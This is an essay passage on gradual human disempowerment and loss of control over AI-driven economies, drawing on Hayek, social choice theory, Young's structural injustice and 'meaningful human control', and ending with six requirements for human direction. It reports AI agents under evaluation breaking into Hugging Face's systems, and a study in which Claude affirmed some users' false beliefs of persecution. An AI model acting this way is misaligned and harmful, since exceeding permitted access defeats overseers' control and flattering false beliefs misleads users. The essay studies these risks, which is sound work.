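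Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, granted that a planner who knew everyone's preferences and all the available means would face only a problem of logic, but no planner can know all that. In his best-known example, a tin mine closes somewhere in the world, or someone finds a new use for the metal. Manufacturers elsewhere see the price rise and use less tin, without needing to know which of these happened or where.

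The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek* explains that a powerful computer would not help the planner because some of the information doesn't exist until people trade. A shopper may discover that she is willing to pay the asking price for a chair only when she sees the chairs selling out. Soviet planners, who had suppressed most such trading at home, consulted prices on international markets.

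Hayek was impressed by how markets correct mistakes, though he did not think they were perfectly efficient. A firm that misjudges its customers loses its own money, so it soon learns from the error, whereas an official who loses other people's money this way has a reason to hide it. In a market, anyone who spots a mistake in the price of tin can profit by correcting it, even though nobody in particular has that job. In *The Results of Human Action but not of Human Design* (1967), Hayek complained that an ancient habit of dividing everything into the natural and the artificial had made orders like the market hard to understand. A language, for example, fits neither category, because people made it but no one designed it.

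Hayek's argument is a strong reason to reject intention as a standard of control. It also lets a defender of the furniture economy point out that nobody designed the old economy either, and that it served people better than the planned ones did. This is a better defense than saying that people made every purchase.

However, a market serves people only under certain conditions, one of which is competition. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of someone who invents an "epipen", an injector for severe allergic reactions, and sells it for $100. Demand is so strong that resellers charge $400, which attracts rival manufacturers until the price falls below $100. The article adds that the price won't fall if a patent or licensing scheme keeps rivals out. In the United States, the list price of a pair of real EpiPens rose from about $100 in 2007 to about $600 in 2016, while few competing injectors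 reached the market.

Another condition is that the buyers are people, or are spending on people's behalf. Suppose a household can pay at most 20 cents for a unit of electricity, and an AI-run data centre that serves other AI-run firms will pay 30. When the price rises above 20 cents, the household turns off its heater and goes cold. The price system has worked as Hayek described, just as it did when his manufacturers used less tin. He showed how prices can coordinate many separate plans without a planner, but whether those plans are mostly people's own depends on who has the money.

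A follower of Hayek could reply that people will own the data centre companies and spend the profits. If they do, and can direct the companies' managers, the market may keep serving them. But whether it does would then depend on who owns the companies and what rights ownership brings, which are legal matters that electricity prices don't determine.

People can keep the power to change an economy without planning what it produces. Hayek's warning about how little central planners can know still applies to the remedy. A parliament would know far too little to set how much timber each AI system should buy. But it would need much less knowledge to tax automated firms, give every citizen shares in them or break up a monopoly.

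### The objection that nobody was ever in control

A more sweeping objection is that humanity never controlled its history, so AI can't take that control away. Much of the evidence for lost control also supports this objection, because some large trends seem to persist whatever people do. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe gave the example of Germany and Japan, whose devastated economies returned to their prewar paths within a decade of the Second World War. And if farming did leave many people less healthy for thousands of years, outcomes failed the test of fit for all that time and nobody could put that right.

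One reply is that control comes in degrees. A medieval farmer could do almost nothing about smallpox, but by 1980 governments had eradicated it. People who have only a little control can still lose it, as someone with poor eyesight can still go blind. This is true, but it doesn't settle how much control has been lost or which standard to measure it by. If automation raised people's living standards while reducing their power to change the economy, an optimist and a pessimist could each point to a real trend.

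A narrower reply is that people would lose the ability to correct outcomes they don't like. This could be true even if nobody ever steered history as a whole. It can be supported with specific cases, such as the Montreal Protocol, and tested with specific questions, such as whether strikes still win concessions. For most of history, most people had little of this ability, and many still have little. It can still be worth keeping, just as the vote is worth keeping although it is also recent and unevenly shared.

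Another reply, which draws on Kulveit and colleagues, accepts the objection entirely. Economies and states have served people partly because they depended on people, and this did not require people to control anything. A village that lives by fishing in a river never controlled the river, but it will go hungry if the river changes course. On this view, AI could end the fortunate dependence of economies and states on people, and "loss of control" is the wrong name for the resulting harm.

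History suggests that this dependence guaranteed little. Slaveholders needed the people they enslaved and treated them brutally for generations. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that societies have done abhorrent things, but argue that those that failed to support basic human needs eventually collapsed because they relied on people. So the need for human work may have limited how badly a society could treat its members, though only very weakly, and a society that could do without them would not have even that limit.

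The objection therefore refutes the claim that AI will end an age in which humanity planned its future, but not the claim about correction, which is the best account of what "losing control" could mean here. No longer being needed is a separate harm. It is also a likely cause of losing the ability to correct outcomes, since people whose work nobody needs have less leverage. The two harms call for different protections: a guaranteed income could replace much of what the fishing village lost, but it would not by itself let anyone move the river back.

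### What the official definitions count

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February, covers scenarios in which AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The quoted phrase doesn't explain what control is, but the second condition treats it as the power to change the outcome, and people who could do so only at extreme cost don't count as being in control.

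The cost clause is new. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the previous edition, which required "no clear path to regaining control". Suppose AI systems ran a country's power grid and food deliveries, and everyone knew how to switch them off, but doing so would cause a famine. The older wording arguably excludes that case, because there is a clear path to regaining control, while the newer wording includes it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its emergency response plans on the distinction between extremely costly and impossible recovery. It also notes that impossible recovery needn't mean extinction, since people could survive indefinitely in a future worse than they wanted.

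The furniture economy could qualify under this wording. But the International AI Safety Report limits its discussion to "active" loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight. It sets aside "passive" loss, in which people come to rely on AI for decisions and other important functions, and covers similar scenarios partly under human autonomy. The word "anyone" also excludes cases where a dictator or a single company could still redirect the AI systems, even though everyone else might have no say. Correctability is the stricter test here because it depends on what the people affected can do.

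*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) comes closer to covering gradual disempowerment, because its definition explicitly includes passively ceding control with no clear path to regaining it.

Other official definitions concern a particular AI system. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the STAMP/STPA paper also quotes, refers to people losing the ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly established, similarly defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Both definitions depend on whether people can change what the system does, but neither requires the loss of that ability to be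 lasting.

That difference affects how to classify the incident that prompted the UN panel's statement. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The February report had said that control could be lost only if a system had sufficient capability, a tendency to use it harmfully and an environment that allowed it. The panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, said that three similar conditions had now come together in a real system. People stopped the agents, so the incident doesn't meet the February definition. It could still count as lost control under the panel's wording, because people who can stop a system only after it has broken into another company's computers can't reliably constrain it.

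Stix and colleagues collect further definitions that use other standards. The definition in a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes any scenario in which an AI system "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers or operators. This again uses the intention standard, and it is so broad that an ordinary software fault might qualify. The research organisation RAND's definition refers to human oversight that fails to constrain an AI system adequately, which is closest to the standby standard.

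Stix and colleagues organize these definitions by ranking events by severity and by how hard they are to stop. A "deviation" causes limited harm, a "bounded" loss of control causes great harm that people can contain, but only with difficulty, and a "strict" loss is permanent and ends in human extinction. They leave out human disempowerment because it is so uncertain. Their chart could not easily show it anyway, because it uses economic impact as a proxy for both severity and persistence. If an economy grew quickly while people lost the power to redirect it, that measure would show no harm.

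## What human direction of AI-driven processes would require

Before people can redirect an economy, someone has to decide where it should go. Writers on AI often leave this decision to "humanity" or "society", but even three people, let alone billions, may be unable to make up their minds the way one person does.

### Three voters and three policies

Suppose the country with the automated furniture trade has three voters and three possible policies. A ban would stop firms from letting AI systems make major decisions. A tax would allow this but give households part of the profits. The third policy, freedom, would leave firms to do as they like.

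A purchasing clerk wants the ban, which would save her job, and would accept the tax as second best. A pensioner wants the tax, which would pay for a larger pension, and likes the ban least because it would keep prices up. The owner of a small furniture firm wants freedom but prefers the ban to the tax, because his larger rivals could easily afford the tax, while the ban would bind all the firms equally.

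| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | ban | tax | freedom |
| Pensioner | tax | freedom | ban |
| Owner | freedom | ban | tax |

The clerk and the owner prefer the ban to the tax. The clerk and the pensioner prefer the tax to freedom. The pensioner and the owner prefer freedom to the ban. Each voter has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. The French philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

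Whoever sets the order of voting can then decide the result. If the voters first compare the ban with the tax, the ban wins and then loses to freedom. If they start with the tax and freedom, the ban wins in the end, and if they start with freedom and the ban, the tax does. The policy held back for the final vote always wins. If officials let an AI system draw up the agenda, the system could decide the result even though it has no vote.

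Such cycles may be uncommon. If three voters ranked three policies at random, a cycle would form about 6% of the time. With an odd number of voters, cycles can't occur if everyone places the policies on the same line from strict to lenient and prefers those closer to their own favourite. The owner breaks this pattern by preferring both extremes to the tax in the middle. If he ranked the ban last instead, the tax would beat both other policies.

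The economist Kenneth Arrow later proved that the difficulty isn't limited to majority voting. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains, no method of combining two or more people's rankings of three or more options meets five conditions that each seem reasonable. The political scientist William Riker took this as proof that populist democracy is impossible. Most researchers now ask which condition a society could relax with the least harm.

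If a fourth outcome is an economy that nobody can change, and all three voters rank it last, it would lose to any of the policies by three votes to none. People may agree to reject an outcome even when they disagree about what they want instead, so rejecting an outcome takes less agreement than planning one. But the economy they all reject will continue while they argue over what should replace it, so they also need a way to decide.

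### Groups that can make up their minds

Groups can have the same trouble with beliefs as with preferences. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) imagine three employees who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to buy it only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable.

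| Employee | Serious danger? | Would the guard work? | Bearable loss? | Give up the rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | yes | no | yes | no |
| Second | no | yes | yes | no |
| Third | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

Each reason for buying the guard has majority support, yet all three employees vote against buying it. They can follow the votes on the reasons and buy something none of them wanted, or follow the vote on the purchase and be unable to defend their decision with the views they hold as a group. List and Pettit prove that no procedure can always avoid such contradictions if it accepts any consistent views from the members, gives every member equal weight and treats every question the same way.

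Organised groups cope by relaxing one of these requirements. A court can vote on the legal issues first and accept the verdict that follows. Groups also have to stay consistent over time. In another of List and Pettit's examples, a political party announces in January that it will cut taxes, and in June that it will spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. If it ignores its earlier decisions when it votes, it might promise a budget that doesn't add up. A party can carry out a plan if it checks new decisions against old ones and revises some of them when they conflict.

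*Collective Wisdom* explains that a group needs an organisational structure for forming joint judgements. Pedestrians who happen to be in a town centre have no such structure. List and Pettit think a group that has one can be an agent in its own right.

Humanity is more like a crowd of pedestrians than an organisation. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) points out that it has no defined seat of authority, no explicit objectives and no deliberately designed means of pursuing them. *Abilities and Obligations* (2023) argues that a large unorganised group can have abilities but can't bear obligations, because an obligation has to guide somebody's action. If so, saying that humanity must stop an AI-driven process gives nobody an instruction, even though humanity may be able to stop it.

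People can still organise for a particular purpose. Chin and colleagues count the protection of the ozone layer as a case in which humanity sensed a problem, decided on a response and carried it out. It did so through the Montreal Protocol, whose member governments meet regularly and make decisions under set rules. A two-thirds majority that includes most of the richer and most of the poorer members can tighten the limits on gases the treaty already covers, and the new limits bind every member, even those that voted against them.

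A group can be well organised without serving the people it affects. A company that dominates the AI market could form consistent judgements and act on them far better than a quarrelsome parliament. To direct an AI-driven process, the people affected therefore need a body that is both organised and accountable to them.

### Who "nobody" leaves out

Saying that nobody chose an outcome can protect people who did make choices. For example, no one set out to put lead into the blood of children around the world, but General Motors and its partners began selling leaded petrol in 1923 even though doctors already knew that lead was poisonous. Thomas Midgley had found in 1921 that a lead compound stopped car engines from knocking. In October 1924, five workers died after making the additive at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey.

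The physiologist Yandell Henderson warned the following year that exhaust fumes would gradually poison the public. A committee appointed by the US Surgeon General found no good grounds for a ban but asked for further research. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

Nobody chose the worldwide result, but company executives chose to sell the fuel, and the committee could have recommended a ban. Motorists who filled up at the only pump in town made neither decision, though their money kept the product on sale.

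The same distinctions apply to AI. A software vendor that removed the option of human approval after customers reported serious errors would deserve more blame than a manager whose firm would have closed without the software. Yet punishing the vendor might change little, because the process will continue if another vendor offers a similar product and the next manager faces the same prices.

### Blame and shared duty

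The American political philosopher Iris Marion Young wanted a kind of responsibility that would apply even with no one to punish. In *Responsibility for Justice*, published in 2011 after her death, she tells the story of Sandy, a single mother of two who has to move because a developer has bought her building. Homes near her job are too expensive, so she spends her savings on a car to get to work. She finally finds a flat but can't pay the three months' rent the landlord wants in advance, so the family may become homeless.

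This could happen to Sandy without anyone she dealt with breaking a law or wishing her harm. Young called her situation a structural injustice, meaning that many people's actions, mostly within accepted rules, combine to put some groups at risk of deprivation or domination while others benefit.

Courts usually look for a person whose wrongful act caused the harm. Young kept this approach for cases such as a landlord who illegally discriminates against tenants. For structural injustice, she proposed a "social connection model", under which everyone who contributes to the process shares a responsibility to change it. They need not feel guilty for taking part, but they have to work with others, since none could change the process alone.

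In the furniture trade, a manager who bought the AI system to keep the firm in business would not be to blame for the fall in wages, but would still have a duty to support a rule that bound every firm. How much each person should do would depend on Young's four considerations: their power over the process, how far they benefit from it, their interest in changing it, and whether they belong to a group that can already act together. A software company has power, a shareholder benefits, and a trade association can speak for all the firms. The clerk who lost her job also shares the responsibility, because she has a strong interest in change and knows what went wrong.

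In a foreword to the book, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected that Young lets people off too lightly, because a duty neglected for years eventually becomes a past fault like any other. Young had worried that blame makes people defensive and distracts them from the work. Nussbaum's point seems right about a trade association that could easily have asked for a new rule, but less convincing about a clerk who took two jobs to pay the rent and missed the meetings.

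Sharing a duty widely also makes it easy to neglect, since each person can hope that others will do the work. Young's four considerations suggest who should start but don't ensure that they will. Her account does, however, avoid the difficulty of requiring humanity to be an agent, because it gives the duty to particular people and institutions.

### Control of a single system

People with a duty to change an AI-driven process would need to know what they were trying to achieve. Diplomats and campaigners who debate autonomous weapons call this goal "meaningful human control", but for years they lacked a detailed theory of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offer one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, based on Fischer and Ravizza's idea of guidance control. Their theory sets two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, which they call tracking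 and tracing.

A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons and the facts that matter to them, so that it would have acted differently had those reasons or facts been different. One image classifier seemed to do this but did not. It correctly distinguished photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, but by detecting snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Its good results depended on a coincidence in the photographs, so they were no evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

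The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Everyone may mean well, but nobody has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility needed to prevent a disaster.

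Adding more people to an approval process doesn't necessarily give humans more control. On 18 May 2026, the anniversary of a 1980 massacre of pro-democracy protesters in Gwangju, Starbucks Korea promoted a tumbler that it called a "tank". Many Koreans thought the slogan mocked the democracy movement, and the company dismissed its chief executive. Chin and colleagues recount reports that an AI tool had produced the slogan and that seven people had taken part in a four-stage approval process. As far as the reports show, none of them understood what they were approving. Some signed without opening the attachments, and someone apparently added the slogan later without sending it for approval.

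Meeting both conditions doesn't make a system's actions right. A commander who knows that a weapon can't distinguish civilians from soldiers, and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway, still has meaningful control of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this, because they want to ensure that someone is in control and can answer for the result, whatever that person's aims.

### A hundred systems under control

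People can control each AI system without controlling what the systems do together. In the game described earlier, 100 firms each gain by delegating decisions to AI, although they all end up worse off. Every firm's system could meet both conditions. If a manager decides to favour local timber, the system buys it, and the manager has trained on the system, knows its limits and accepts responsibility for what it does. All 100 firms could pass an inspection and still end up worse off.

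Yet the managers' regret doesn't change the combined result, since each firm still gains by delegating. The result would be the same if they were pleased with it, so it doesn't track their reasons. The inspector couldn't trace it to anyone either, because each manager can answer for only one firm. None has the job of understanding the combined result, and none could reasonably take responsibility for what the other 99 decided.

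Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could reply that the inspector was too lenient. They leave open whose reasons a system should track and accept that a legislator's reasons may matter more than the user's. A system that gave every firm's interests equal weight would advise its manager not to delegate, and if all 100 managers followed that advice, they would avoid the loss.

If only one firm followed the advice of an AI system that served the public interest, it would be at a disadvantage. Competition would tend to drive out such systems unless a rule required every firm to use one. An inspector would have to examine the rules for the whole industry to find out whether the systems could last.

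Even then, a system may lack the information to detect a combined effect. The pricing agents in the experiments had no figures on what customers could afford, and an agent that has data only on its own sales can't easily detect whether a rival is following its prices.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's remarks on self-driving cars suggest that people can also improve control over a system by changing its surroundings. If a car can't deal safely with cyclists and pedestrians, road planners can give it a separate lane. Legislators could similarly leave the 100 firms' AI systems unchanged and tax delegation until it was no longer profitable.

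### Measuring people's influence

Researchers have started to measure how AI affects people's control over their lives, mostly one person or conversation at a time. The largest such study, *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Its researchers came from Anthropic, which makes Claude, and two other institutions. They included Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

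Researchers looked for conversations with Claude that could give users a false picture of reality, replace their moral judgements with Claude's, or lead them to hand over decisions that ought to express their own values. A smaller Claude model first removed mostly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger one then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each danger. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since it counts "mild" as agreeing with "moderate".

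Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a potentially false picture of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. In some of the cases found, Claude assured users that relatives or intelligence agencies really were persecuting them. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were rated at least moderate for one of the dangers, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

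The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they had acted against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because a user who regrets taking Claude's advice may never go back to say so.

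In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. This may reflect changes in the models, in who gives ratings, or in how much users confide. Users gave these cases a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were lower when users had acted against their values, but still above average when they had adopted false beliefs. A company that trained its models mainly to please users could therefore make the problem worse while its ratings improved.

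Other researchers have tested the assistants, or what people can do without them. HumanAgencyBench, which Sturgeon and colleagues released in 2025, scores AI assistants on six kinds of behaviour, such as asking users to clarify what they want and leaving important decisions to them. Chin and colleagues describe randomised trials from 2026 in which some participants worked with an AI assistant until the researchers removed it without warning. In a test on fractions, these participants then solved 57% of the problems, while people who had never had the assistant solved 73%. The trials are stronger evidence about causes than the Claude study because the researchers assigned the assistant at random, but they don't show whether the difference lasts.

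### What measures of individuals miss

People can do well on all these measures while collectively losing influence. Suppose a purchasing manager asks Claude to write a program that chooses timber suppliers. Claude tells the manager nothing false, passes no moral judgement and writes a program that works. The Claude study would probably have screened this conversation out or rated it "none". About 40% of the conversations in the study were about software development, which looks like its safest large category, but firms would automate the furniture trade through requests like this one. The researchers leave these structural forms of disempowerment to future work.

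Giving each person better information can make a group's decisions worse. Condorcet showed that if voters are each more likely to be right than wrong, and make their mistakes independently, the majority of a large group is very likely to be right. If 101 citizens vote on whether an AI system is safe, and each has a 60% chance of judging correctly, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all instead follow the same AI adviser, which is right 80% of the time, each citizen judges better than before, but they all make the same mistakes, so the majority is right only 80% of the time. Testing the citizens one by one would show their improvement but miss the decline in the group's accuracy.

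With many independent advisers of the same quality, the majority would almost never be wrong, so it matters how many different systems people use. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that by late 2025 three companies supplied 88% of the market for language models that businesses pay to build into their own software. These companies' models don't make all the same mistakes, but they may share many because they learn from overlapping data.

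Measures of a whole society have the opposite weakness, because they can hide differences between people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes human agency on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (strong human influence), and acknowledges that this leaves open how influence is distributed. A society in which everyone scores 0.5 has the same average as one in which half score 1 and half score 0. Similarly, labour's share of output, one of the figures Kulveit and colleagues use, could stay at 60% while most of it went to a small group of engineers and everyone else lost their bargaining power.

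A more direct measure would test whether outcomes change when people's wishes do. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) tried this with US policy, comparing 1,779 proposed changes with surveys of what Americans at different income levels wanted. After accounting for the wishes of affluent people and interest groups, they found that average citizens' wishes had almost no separate effect. Critics replied that middle-income and affluent Americans agreed on about 90% of the proposals, which left few cases for telling their influence apart. Researchers could similarly compare how much public demands change what firms do in industries that rely heavily on AI and in industries that don't.

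### Requirements for a whole process

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Whoever is in control must be able to set and change goals, sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene. They also need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, and the parts of the system must not work against the whole.

The human capacity to do a job is easy to lose because it looks like waste until something unusual happens. The Swedish payments company Klarna replaced much of its customer service with an AI system that it said did the work of 700 agents. Routine questions took less than a quarter of the time, but service got much worse in unusual cases, and the company promised to hire people again. It could do so because people outside the company still had the skills. If every firm had made the same change 20 years earlier,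 Klarna might have found nobody to hire.

Financial regulators have experience protecting a whole system from failures in one large firm. They sort the world's most important banks into five levels, with stricter capital requirements at each higher level, and keep the highest level empty to discourage any bank from growing into it. Chin and colleagues suggest that an AI company's obligations could likewise increase with its importance.

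Applied to a whole trade or economy, and combined with tracking and tracing, their account leads to six requirements:

1. An organised body that answers to the people affected can make rules for every firm that matters to the outcome. It is failing if most of those people have long wanted a limit and no institution has the authority to impose one.
2. Someone has the job of measuring what the AI systems do together. This is failing if regulators can't say roughly what share of hiring, lending or pricing decisions the systems make.
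3. The combined result changes when people's reasons for wanting it change. One ineffective law may simply be a bad law, but if legislators pass several, firms obey them and the result stays the same, this requirement isn't being met.
4. At least one official understands the combined result and accepts responsibility for acting on it. This is failing if, after a serious harm, every firm can show that its own system worked as intended and no official had a duty to look at them all.
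5. People keep enough skills and alternative suppliers to do without any one AI system or company. A hospital can test this by switching off its main AI system for a day. It has failed the test if the staff can't treat urgent cases safely.
6. The body that makes the rules can enforce them against the companies it depends on. This is failing if a government drops a rule because its only AI supplier threatens to withdraw the systems that pay pensions and collect taxes.
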